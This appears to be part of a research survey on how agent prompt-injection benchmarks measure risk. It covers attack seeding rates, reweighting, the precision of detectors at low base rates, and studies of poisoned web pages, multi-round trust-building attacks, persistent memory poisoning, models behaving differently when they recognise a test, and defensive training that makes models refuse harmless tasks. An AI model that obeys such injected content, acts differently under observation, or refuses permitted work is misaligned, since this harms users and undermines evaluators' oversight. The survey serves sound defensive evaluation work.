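| GLM-5.2 | 54.7%, 50.0%, 60.9% | 34.4%, 47.6%, 39.1% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 59.4%, 63.8%, 65.1% | 54.7%, 51.7%, 46.8% |
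| MiniMax M3 | 43.8%, 37.7%, 40.3% | 29.7%, 35.0%, 38.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 26.6%, 45.2%, 31.7% | 25.0%, 24.6%, 23.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.7%, 59.3%, 69.4% | 35.5%, 42.6%, 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 53.1%, 67.7%, 64.5% | 26.6%, 36.7%, 48.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9%, 37.7%, 43.8% | 18.8%, 30.6%, 37.5% |

With the standard prompt, the ten agents endorsed a fake brand in an average of 43%, 48% and 51% of exposed runs as the pages became more persuasive. The cautious prompt lowered these averages to 29%, 36% and 39%. It helped Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 a lot, but GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all.

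The traces partly explain why caution was not enough. The cautious prompt raised the share of exposed runs in which the agent found independent evidence about the fake brand from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same at all three levels of fake quality, yet endorsements still rose with quality. Agents seemed to check better fakes just as often but to be less likely to reverse their judgment after finding independent evidence. The finding about reversals is based on very few cases, because an agent accepted a fake and then found such evidence in only 23 runs with the cautious prompt.

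Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B endorsed fewer fakes when they could search repeatedly than when they received the top pages from a single search. With the standard prompt, turning on explicit reasoning also cut the rate of endorsing fakes from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen.

HAE-GEO's utility scores are harder to interpret, because a language model rates the usefulness of each answer from 0 to 2 without being told which pages are fake. With the standard prompt, all ten agents scored higher on the poisoned web than on the clean one. GLM-5.2 rose from 1.42 to 1.84. Poisoned pages are unlikely to improve shopping advice, so the judge probably gave credit for confident answers about fake brands, on which the clean web has no information. The cautious prompt lowered every agent's usefulness score on the poisoned web, by 0.01 to 0.27 points, but some of that drop may come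 from agents declining to recommend products that don't exist.

### What 1% of a corpus means after a search

Poisoned pages make up 1.06% of HAE-GEO's collection, so an agent that saw ten pages at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing a poisoned one. But the published percentages are consistent with agents seeing a poisoned page in 54 to 64 of 120 runs, or roughly half. Since only 64 of the questions involve a fake brand, agents saw a poisoned page in at least 84% of the runs where a relevant one existed.

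The difference arises because search returns the pages that best match the question. For a question about a particular brand of sunscreen, the five pages that promote it are among the best matches in the collection, and the pages about power banks are irrelevant. Half of the 120 questions ask the agent to verify something, and if the question names a fake brand, the search engine has little to return except the pages promoting it. An agent also counts as exposed if a brand name appears in the title of a search result, even if it never opens a poisoned page.

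The 1% figure is therefore a poor measure of the risk per task. Adding another 72,000 clean pages about garden furniture would cut it to about 0.5% but leave agents' exposure to hostile pages almost unchanged. The share of questions that someone has targeted matters more, and here it is 64 of 120, or 53%. An evaluator who wants a version of HAE-GEO with rare attacks should add questions that nobody has targeted rather than unrelated clean pages.

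The mix of questions also affects any rate that includes unexposed runs. On the web poisoned with the strongest pages, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed a fake in 51.6% of exposed runs but in about 27% of all 120 runs.

Nobody knows whether 1% is a realistic share of fake reviews for a contested product. It is about 9,000 times the upper limit of 1.2 hostile pages per million from the Common Crawl scan, but that scan would have missed fake reviews.

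### The suites compared

The table counts one clean run per clean task. "Runs attacked" means runs in which the environment or the request contains an attack, even if the agent never encounters it.

| Suite | Runs attacked | Hostile share within a run | Clean controls | Harmless lookalikes | Attacks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | All | 100% of the tool output | None | None | Fixed | Whether the model pursues the attacker's goal |
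| AgentDojo | 87% | Planted text among ordinary data | 97 tasks | None | Fixed by default | Programs check the task and the attack |
| WASP | 69% | Planted text on an ordinary site | 37 tasks | None | Fixed | Attack success only |
| ClawSafety | All | One channel in a full workspace | None | None | Fixed, after refinement by hand | Whether the agent completes the harmful action |
| StakeBench | All runs in the main results | Planted text in a working shop, or in the request | Some cases | None | Fixed | A language model judges attack success, erratic behavior and, for planted attacks, task disruption |
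| REEF | All security runs | Planted page element, or text in the request | Same tasks without attacks | None | Random and adaptive | Programs check the website's state |
| WebTrap Farm | At least half | A trap on the task's page, or a harmful request | A harmless twin for each attack | Risky pages without attack text | Fixed | Page events, plus a language model for harmful requests |
| MetaPI | About 63% | One text field in the data the agent reads | Same tasks without attacks | None | Adaptive, up to 12 rounds | Programs where possible, otherwise a language model |
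| HAE-GEO | 75%, with exposure in about half of those | 1.06% of the corpus, more after a search | Same questions on a clean web | Real promotional pages | Fixed, at three strengths | Programs for endorsement, a language model for usefulness |

Only HAE-GEO states an item seeding ratio that can be compared with a field measurement. In most of the others, the designers place the payload where the agent is almost sure to find it. *INFUSE* does this in its 40 software and system tasks, where the agent probably needs the material that an attacker can poison. Hostile content is no sparser in test sets for detectors. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), for example, consists of 38,675 page pairs.

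### No suite takes its seeding rate from the field

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published benchmark that sets its seeding rate from field measurements. Those measurements became available only this year, with the web study by Khodayari and colleagues in April and the GitHub census later. Copying the field rate exactly would also be impractical, because at one hostile page in 124,000, a suite would need millions of page views to produce a few dozen exposures.

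Some designers use evidence from the field to decide what attacks look like. Bi and colleagues collected real cases of manipulated product information before designing their poisoned pages, and StakeBench limits its attackers to text that real reviewers and sellers control. WebTrap Farm instead includes an attack method only if at least two earlier studies have shown that it works. This makes the suite reproducible but favors methods that researchers like to study.

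The types of attack in benchmarks still differ from those on the web. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the text and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Most benchmarks concentrate on visible attacks that come in one piece and apply unconditionally, while hidden text appears mainly in a few specialized suites. On the open web, 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to a person viewing the page. Of the 144 possible pairs of attack properties, 19 appear in none of the nine benchmarks.

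A larger benchmark doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. LLMail-Inject, collected in a public contest, has 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant, but they cover only four scenarios.

Benchmarks are just as unrepresentative in the strength of their attacks, which can be weaker or stronger than in a natural sample. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated methods to optimize the payload, while benchmarks still relied mainly on handwritten templates. The benchmark built from the public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* is at the other extreme, because each of its 2,679 attacks had already succeeded against at least one model.

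## How does an agent's score change when attacks are made rare?

An evaluator can use two short formulas to adjust a benchmark's results to real-world attack rates. The adjustment changes utility scores by many points and can reverse the ranking of two agents. It relies on the barely tested assumption that an agent resists attacks equally well when they are rare.

### Two formulas

Let e be the chance of exposure per task and a the attack success rate. As in the login-crash example, the overall compromise rate is their product:

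overall compromise rate = e × a

For utility, split the tasks into exposed and unexposed ones. The agent completes the unexposed share, 1 − e, at its clean utility, and the exposed share at its utility under attack:

overall utility = (1 − e) × clean utility + e × utility under attack

Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks when no attack is present and 60% when it is exposed to one, and has a 10% attack success rate.

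| Tasks with exposure | Overall utility | Overall compromise rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 10% |
| Half | 70% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 79.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 4,100 | 79.995% | 0.0024% (1 in 41,000) |

The agent behaves identically in every row. The last row uses the estimate for reading 30 random web pages per task and counts injections of any kind.

By the same arithmetic, if only one task in 4,100 contained an attack from the adaptive attacker in *ANGLER*, the agents tested in that paper would complete 61.9% of tasks instead of 44.4%, and the attacker would succeed in about one task in 20,000.

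Rankings can change too. A more cautious agent might complete 76% of clean tasks and 74% of attacked ones. It would score higher than the first agent whenever exposure exceeds 22%, so it would win on most current benchmarks. At one exposure in 4,100 tasks, it would lose by four points. The better choice also depends on how much harm a successful attack does.

In these formulas, the attack rate and the agent's score under attack need to count attacks in the same way. In the login-crash example, the agent completed 75 of the 100 runs that contained the planted comment, but it never opened the comment in 20 of the 100. If it completed 18 of those 20, in line with its clean utility of 90%, then it completed 57 of the 80 runs in which it did open the comment, or 71%. An evaluator can combine the 75% with the share of tasks that contain an attack, or the 71% with the share in which the agent reads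 one.

Agents also differ in how often they miss a planted attack. *MobileProbe* (2026) tested three agents that operate phone apps. The agents missed the planted text in 10.8% to 15.7% of runs when the attacks were placed along a different agent's path, and in 3.6% to 6.0% when they were placed along each agent's own path.

### Why realistic seeding measures almost nothing

If an evaluator skipped the formulas and ran 1,000 tasks with attacks at the field rate of one exposure in 4,100 tasks, the chance that none of them contained an attack would be (1 − 1/4,100)^1,000, or about 78%. An agent that obeys every injection would therefore get a perfect security score about 78% of the time. An agent with a 10% attack success rate would get one about 98% of the time.

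The precision with which a test can estimate a, the chance that an attack succeeds, depends on the number of exposures, not the number of tasks. An agent resists n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − a)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for a gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If no attack succeeds in 300 exposures, a is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Collecting 300 exposures from natural tasks would take about 1.2 million tasks. Collecting 300 exposures to text that is hostile to the user, which an agent would meet in at most one task in 28,000, would take at least 8.4 million tasks.

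*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how far a test without failures should shift belief from a given failure rate toward half that rate. Suppose an agent's attack success rate is either 10% or 5%. If every run exposes the agent to an attack, 13 runs without a successful attack are enough to halve the odds in favor of the higher rate. With natural tasks, where only one run in 4,100 exposes the agent to an attack, the same shift takes about 57,000 runs. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with this standard and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

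### Oversample, then reweight

Weighting a benchmark's runs gives an estimate of the agent's score in ordinary use, even if the benchmark contains far more attacks. Pollsters do the same when they interview extra members of a small minority, then give each one less weight in the national average. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 clean runs and 1,000 exposed runs, but only one real task in 4,100 is exposed. Each run's weight is its group's share of ordinary use divided by the group's share of the test, which is about 2 for a clean run and 1/2,050 for an exposed one. If the agent completes 800 clean tasks and 600 exposed ones, and attacks succeed in 100 of the exposed runs, the weighted results are 79.995% utility and one compromise in 41,000 tasks, as in the table.

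With 100 successes in 1,000 exposures, the 95% interval for a, the attack success rate per exposure, runs from 8.3% to 12.0%. If the exposure rate is correct, the overall compromise rate is between one in 49,000 and one in 34,000 tasks. Natural sampling would need about 4.1 million tasks to match this precision.

The exposure rate, e, is much less certain. The scenario table above gives a range of 1 in 265,000 to 1 in 280 for random browsing, so this agent's overall compromise rate could be from 1 in 2.65 million to 1 in 2,800. More benchmark runs won't narrow that range. Evaluators should therefore publish a separately so that readers can combine it with a better estimate of e when one appears.

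Reweighting can't correct for attacks that the benchmark leaves out. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which oversamples questions that a model is likely to get wrong, states formally that the estimate is unbiased only if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test. A suite without forged error logs therefore can't measure how an agent responds to them, whatever weights the evaluator chooses.

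It is also a problem if a suite has few examples of a common type of attack. Reweighted estimates become very noisy when a few failures carry most of the weight, according to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). For example, 87% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were invisible. If only 10 of a suite's 1,000 attacks use hidden text, matching that mix would give those 10 attacks 87% of the weight.

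The evaluator must also reweight by type of task if exposure and vulnerability rise together. Suppose that 90% of an agent's tasks are ordinary browsing, with one exposure in 28,000 tasks and a 2% attack success rate. The other 10% are searches for contested products, with one exposure in 100 and a 40% attack success rate. Multiplying the exposure rate by the attack success rate for each type, then averaging across tasks, gives one compromise in about 2,500 tasks. Averaging the two rates first and then multiplying them gives one in 16,700, which understates the risk almost sevenfold.

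Clean runs need more attention than they usually get. At an exposure rate of one in 4,100, attacks lower the example agent's overall utility by 0.005 points, so nearly all the uncertainty in overall utility comes from the clean runs. With AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks and a clean utility of 80%, the margin of error is about eight points in either direction, about twice the four-point gap between the two imaginary agents above.

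Oversampling attacks isn't enough to estimate an agent's failure rate if the agent almost never falls for them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur often. Its method alters a model's weights to make a chosen failure more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. Outside evaluators can't use this method on closed models because they don't have access to the weights.

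### Pairs, clusters and intervals

Running the same task with and without an attack measures the damage more precisely than comparing different tasks, because the task's difficulty cancels out. *INFUSE* runs each task clean and under every attack that fits it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a standard reference on the statistics of model testing, similarly recommends comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question. Repeating runs also improves precision. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that on a coding test of 164 questions, averaging repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from about four points to one or two.

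Evaluators can save effort by repeating only the part of a run after the planted text appears. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) replays an AgentDojo run up to the moment the planted text enters the agent's context, then lets the agent continue from there several times. Every continuation is an exposed run, so the share in which the agent obeys estimates *a* directly. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

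However, ten continuations from one starting point are not ten independent tests. Suppose 30 payloads are each tried on ten tasks, and none of the 300 exposures succeeds. If each payload would work on either all ten tasks or none, there are only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on a is about 10%, not 1%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors that account for such clusters can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

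One remedy is to resample whole clusters instead of single runs. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) does this 10,000 times to calculate its intervals. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs, so the paper reports its results three ways, with those runs left out, counted as resisted, and counted as compromised.

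Exposures in ordinary use also cluster. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that search tools can return the same user-written page for many related questions. An operator expecting an average of 240 exposures a day might therefore see none for weeks and then thousands in an afternoon.

Even a perfect score, with no successful attacks, needs a confidence interval. *DefenseComposer* (2026) gives an upper limit of 8.8% on the true success rate after zero successes in 40 runs, and *Learning to Inject* gives 2.6% after zero successes in 144 cases. Both use a slightly more conservative method than the rule of three.

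Some published attack success rates count an attack as successful if it works at least once in several tries, so they don't measure success per exposure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that researchers can raise the rate of any attack this way. An attack that works 10% of the time succeeds at least once in eight independent tries 57% of the time. Using 57% as *a* in the formula would overstate the risk of a single encounter nearly sixfold.

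### Does the attack success rate stay the same?

Reweighting assumes that a is the same whether attacks are common or rare. This is true by design within most benchmarks. The agent starts each run with an empty context, so cutting the share of attacked runs from 90% to 1% changes nothing in any single run.

Ordinary use can differ from the benchmark in ways that affect *a*. An exposed task may contain a smaller amount of hostile text, or the text may appear later. An agent with memory may start the task with a long record of harmless work in its context. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and its developers may have trained it on far more attacks than it will ever encounter in use.

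Attacks tend to succeed more often when the agent sees more hostile text. In the product tests by Luo and Chen, altering all top three pages fooled 12 models between 13.3% and 73.8% of the time, compared with at most 27% for a single page. *AgentLAB* (2026) found that attacks spread over several turns of a conversation succeeded more often as the number of turns grew.

*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added one to five coordinated false documents to the search results of a research agent answering 25 questions. The documents had to outrank real pages to reach the agent. A single document had little effect, but with all five, 26.4% of the claims in the final report, weighted by their likely influence on readers, matched the planted story. Tests on other research agents suggested that the false documents' share of the search results matters more than their number.

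These experiments vary how much hostile text an exposed task contains, not how often exposure occurs. An agent that meets hostile pages by chance will almost always meet just one. At the web-wide rate, only about one exposed task in 8,200 would contain a second. An evaluator modeling random browsing should therefore use the success rate for a single page. This doesn't apply to a paid campaign, which publishes many pages about the same product, such as the 13 articles for the Apollo-9.

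The position of the text also matters, though partly because it affects exposure. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) varied which of an agent's first five tool calls returned planted instructions. The agent ran GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in 20 scenarios.

| Tool call with the planted text | Followed | Resisted | Never reached | Success per run | Success per encounter |
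|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% |

Success per run falls from 60% to 20% between the first and second calls, but success per encounter falls only from 67% to 57%. Most of the drop in success per run occurs because the agent finished before it reached the planted text. Success per encounter seems to fall further at later calls, but that could be chance because there are seven or fewer encounters at each position.

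The type of file can change how often an agent follows injected instructions, even when the agent reads the text. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, put identical instructions in different parts of a software project. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often in documentation, such as a README or a to-do list, as in code or data files. A benchmark that puts every attack in a README would therefore overstate the risk from attacks in data files.

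### After a long harmless stretch

If attacks are rare, an agent will usually have read a lot of harmless text before it meets one. Some evidence from chatbots suggests this can weaken defenses. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) inserted passages from old books between a chatbot's safety instructions and an attack in the user's message. With enough harmless text in between, models with safety instructions resisted the attack less often than models without any. These attacks came from the user, so the result may not apply to attacks that an agent finds in a web page.

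The most relevant experiment on agents concerns a website that is helpful at first. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built 56 mock office environments in which a coding agent carried out a business task and could consult a site that the attacker controlled. The site gave help zero, one, three or five times, and the agent could check that the help was correct. The site then requested a harmful action that the user had not asked for and the task never required. The server recorded whether the agent took this action.

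With no earlier help, the attack succeeded in 25.0% of environments against Codex running GPT-5.5 and in 37.5% against ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash. After five rounds of help, it succeeded in 85.7% against Codex and 67.9% against ZCode. Two other attack methods also worked more often after five rounds, although the increases on Codex were much smaller.

An environment counted as compromised if either of two attempts succeeded, so the rate per attempt could be as low as half of each figure. Codex's rate per attempt was still at least 43% after five rounds of help, compared with at most 25% without help. For ZCode, the possible ranges with and without help overlap slightly, so the increase per attempt is less certain.

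This is good evidence that harmless experience can raise a, but the help came from the same site as the attack and concerned the same task. An agent that has read 4,000 unrelated clean pages has no similar reason to trust the next one. More rounds of help also meant a longer context, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the help from the effect of the length.

The effect also depends on the agent's safeguards. Xu and colleagues added a rule that a sensitive action must come from the user or the company's own systems, be necessary for the task, and have the company's authorization. With this rule, no attack succeeded and both agents completed every task. The rule doesn't depend on how helpful a site has been, so earlier help gave the attacker no advantage.

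An attacker who can read the harmless history may also use it to write injections that fit the context better. In *ContextLure* (2026), attackers did this with earlier conversations, without changing them, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 20.3% to 33.8%. A long clean record could therefore raise the attack success rate even if the agent's caution doesn't change.

An agent's memory can also violate the formulas' assumption that an attack affects only the task in which the agent encounters it. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), some attacks that failed at first left text in the agent's memory or skills, and that text took effect in later sessions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that poisoned memories often still worked after five harmless interactions. If every exposure left a false memory that stayed active for the next 100 tasks, one exposure in 4,100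 tasks would put about one task in 41 at risk. For an agent with memory, e should therefore include tasks in which the agent retrieves old hostile text as well as those in which it reads new hostile text.

### Recognizing a test

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents often remarked that their task looked like a test, though according to the study this was probably not the main reason for their behavior. If a model is more careful whenever it recognizes a test, the measured *a* will be too low for ordinary use. More runs won't fix this. Kaur argues that when a model adopts one strategy for the whole test, the evaluator gets many observations of that strategy but little information about the model's behavior elsewhere.

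Making attacks rarer within a benchmark probably wouldn't help much either. An artificial website or a crude injection looks just as artificial when it appears in one run out of 1,000. More realistic environments would address this more directly, and reweighting would still account for the attack rate.

### Caution learned from attacks

Training can make an agent's behavior depend on how common attacks were in the training data, even if the agent has no memory of earlier tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested small models that had gone through two kinds of defensive training. The original models produced a valid first action on about 97% of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, while the trained models did so on between 23% and 54%. The agents had not yet read any outside text, so nothing suspicious in the environment could have caused these failures. Models trained with a later method,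 Meta SecAlign, produced valid first actions on 95% of tasks and had a completion rate only one point below that of a model without defensive training, though the two used slightly different versions of Llama.

*PIPETTE* (2026) found that clean utility fell after training on two sets of automatically generated attacks. One small Qwen model completed 61.9% of clean AgentDojo tasks before training and between 49.5% and 60.8% afterwards, depending on the attacks and the training method. A small Llama model fell from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9%. However, *SecPO* (2026) trained a larger Qwen model against attacks, and the model's average score on six utility tests was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after.

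The closest thing to an experiment on attack frequency comes from chatbot training. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models either on harmful requests alone or on the same requests mixed with an equal number of harmless ones that resembled attacks. An eight-billion-parameter model refused 14–17% of plain harmless requests after training on the mixed data, compared with 32–36% after training on harmful requests alone. Its refusals of harmless requests that looked like attacks fell from 74–84% to 30–51%. But the success rate of attacks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another.

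Making attacks less common in training made the models more useful and somewhat less secure. Both conditions used the same harmful examples, so the change came from adding harmless ones. The test compared only two mixtures, 100% and 50% harmful, both far from the rates agents meet in practice. The models also answered requests without using tools.

### Rarer attacks may be stronger

Attackers who can't reach an agent often may put more work into each attempt. *BrowseSafe++* tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections, which succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. It then revised the injection in response to the agent, for up to 64 attempts per task. The attack success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five.

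The higher figures measure whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, so e should be the chance that someone targets the task and can keep trying, rather than the chance of meeting a single injection. An agent that faces such an attacker in one task out of 100,000 could have a higher overall compromise rate than one that meets a fixed injection in one task out of 10,000. For Sonnet 5, whose rate under fixed injections was 2.05%, the overall rates would be about one in 326,000 with the persistent attacker and one in 488,000 with the fixed injection.

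### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how often a live agent meets attacks across a long series of tasks. A direct test would give 200 office tasks to each of many identical copies of an agent that keeps memories between tasks. One group of copies would meet an attack in half of its tasks, a second in one out of 20, and a third in none. The third group would represent ordinary use, because if agents met an attack once in 4,100 tasks, about 95% of 200-task series would contain no attack.

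Every copy would then get the same final task, with the same attack placed where the agent has to read it. A duplicate of each copy, with the same memories, would do the final task without the attack, to show whether the earlier attacks had also changed clean utility. The earlier attacks would need to be unrelated to the last one and leave no instructions in memory, and all three groups would have to read the same amount of text. As a control, the experimenters would erase some copies' memories before the final task, which should remove any difference between the groups.

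Detecting a rise in a from 10% to 20% would take about 200 series per group, or 40,000 tasks. Replaying the final task of each series several times would add some precision with few extra runs, though replays from the same series would not be independent. If a were the same in all three groups, evaluators could keep using short attacked runs and reweight them. If a were highest in the group with no earlier attacks, they would need to measure it after a long clean history, because short tests would understate the risk for agents with memory.

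## What happens to detectors when attacks are rare?

Developers often pair an agent with a detector that flags suspected attacks. Some detectors screen text before the agent reads it, while others check the agent's actions, either one at a time or after the session ends. When attacks are rarer, a larger share of a detector's alerts are false, so each alert is less trustworthy, even though the detector treats any single item the same way.

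### From error rates to precision

Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are real attacks. It depends on the base rate π, the detection rate d (the share of attacks that the detector flags) and the false-positive rate f (the share of harmless items that it flags). Real alerts make up πd of all items and false alerts make up (1 − π)f, so

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple statistical model that looks for hijacked sessions in records of agents' tool calls. It flagged 77.1% of the attacked sessions and 19.2% of the harmless ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 sessions, of which 2% contain a successful attack:

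- Of the 20 attacked sessions, it flags 77.1%, or about 15.4.
- Of the 980 harmless sessions, it flags 19.2%, or about 188.2.

Precision is 15.4 / (15.4 + 188.2), or 0.076. An analyst reviewing the alerts would open about 12 harmless sessions for every hijacked one.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they trust an alert because the detector catches most attacks, without considering how rare attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this idea to systems that monitor computers for break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how well they can perform.

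In the example, catching every attack would raise the model's precision only from 7.6% to 9.6%, while halving its false-positive rate would raise precision to 14%. The odds that an alert is real equal the odds that any item is an attack multiplied by d/f, the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. Here the odds are 1 to 49 before the alert and the ratio is about 4, so the odds after the alert are about 1 to 12.

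The ratio of a detector's true positive rate to its false positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate, so neither does the order of detectors ranked by precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, reports that if 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's alerts are right, but the ranking of the tools is the same at any rate. A test set full of attacks can therefore show which detector has the best precision but greatly overstate how often its alerts would be right when attacks are rare.

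Even 2% is far above the rates measured in ordinary content. At one injection in 124,000 web pages, a detector that caught every injection and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for each real injection. At one attack in 3.3 million GitHub items, it would raise about 33,000 for each attack. For half of its alerts to be real, its false-positive rate would have to be about as low as the base rate. The GitHub census had the same problem, since only about 3% of the items the language model labeled as attacks were real attacks.

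### Results at a 2% attack rate

This effect is hard to see in most published evaluations because attacks are so common in their test sets. In the audit by Abbasi and colleagues, the attack share ranged from 16% to 86%. With the same error rates, the model above would have a precision of about 43% at the lowest share and 96% at the highest. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a monitoring benchmark outside the audit, does report precision at a stated base rate. It uses 8%, an estimate of how often users' own requests are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave.

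Abbasi and colleagues ran their own tests on the *AgentDrift* dataset, which contains 12,536 artificial agent sessions generated by a Llama model. Of these, 5,536 contain successful attacks, 1,500 contain attacks that the agent resisted, and 4,000 are ordinary. The other 1,500 are hard negatives, meaning harmless sessions whose content resembles an attack. The main test pool had 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, and the researchers calculated what precision would be if attacks were rarer.

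The researchers set each trained detector's alarm threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta for using a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior, such as session length and number of tools | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
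| Behavior plus counts of each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behavior plus the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word frequencies in the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 100% (at least 77%) |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

AUROC, a common summary score, is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. It doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC of 0.879 even though 92% of its alerts would be false when attacks are rare.

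The word-frequency detector's nearly perfect results probably come from learning how the dataset was made. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones, and real attackers have no reason to follow that pattern.

The 2% rate is also high, because it counts only sessions in which an attack succeeds. The researchers' main results stop at 1% because their test pool was too small to test lower rates. By their formula, the detector with 7.6% precision at the 2% rate has only 0.4% precision when one session in 1,000 contains a successful attack. In the earlier web example, an attack succeeded in only one task in 41,000. At that rate, the detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each correct one.

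### Which harmless content the test includes

A detector's false-positive rate depends on which harmless sessions the tester chose. One detector had 7.6% precision at a 2% attack rate when 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives, a threefold difference.

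The right mix of hostile and benign content depends on where the agent works. A detector that flagged all the hidden AI-directed text in the GitHub census would have a precision of about 2%. Using a language model as a judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *AgentDrift* used one to screen its sessions, and it also misclassified hard negatives.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, studied both effects in detectors that screen prompts rather than agent sessions. Their best detector, a small language model trained to recognize injections, scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate. The test set was 53% attacks. The researchers then calculated precision for rarer attacks, using the error rates at the detector's chosen threshold:

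| Share of prompts that are attacks | Best detector's precision | Precision of a second trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 1% | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% | 3.8% |

These figures assume ordinary harmless prompts, of which the best detector flags about 1%. Shire and Kim also gathered 872 harmless prompts about security, AI instructions and similar topics from public collections, and the same detector flagged 31% of them. If such prompts made up a tenth of harmless traffic, the detector's precision at a 1% attack rate would fall from 43% to below 20%.

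Changing the threshold doesn't fix these false alarms. None of the trained detectors had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the harmless security-related prompts. The best detector gave an attack score of at least 0.9 to about a third of the full set of hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One likely cause is reliance on individual words. A simpler word-based detector gave heavy weight to words such as "disregard", "system" and "hidden", and it scored a request for help writing an attack-resistant system prompt as 85% likely to be an attack.

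Shire and Kim tried to reduce false positives by adding 419 hard negatives they had written themselves to the detector's training data and retraining it. Its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on other hard negatives they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. The detector had apparently learned to recognize the researchers' style of hard negative. Training on hard negatives from real traffic might work better, but they did not test that.

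### Detectors on a new benchmark

A developer can calculate a detector's precision only if its detection and false-positive rates apply in their own setting. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on *AgentDrift* and tested them on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. None did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same types of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo sessions contain usable signals. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, and the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure.

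AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on either benchmark, did perform well on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93 using either language model. However, Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark. The false-positive rate was less stable across benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on *AgentDrift*. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on *AgentDrift*. AgentDojo has no hard negatives, which may explain some of the difference.

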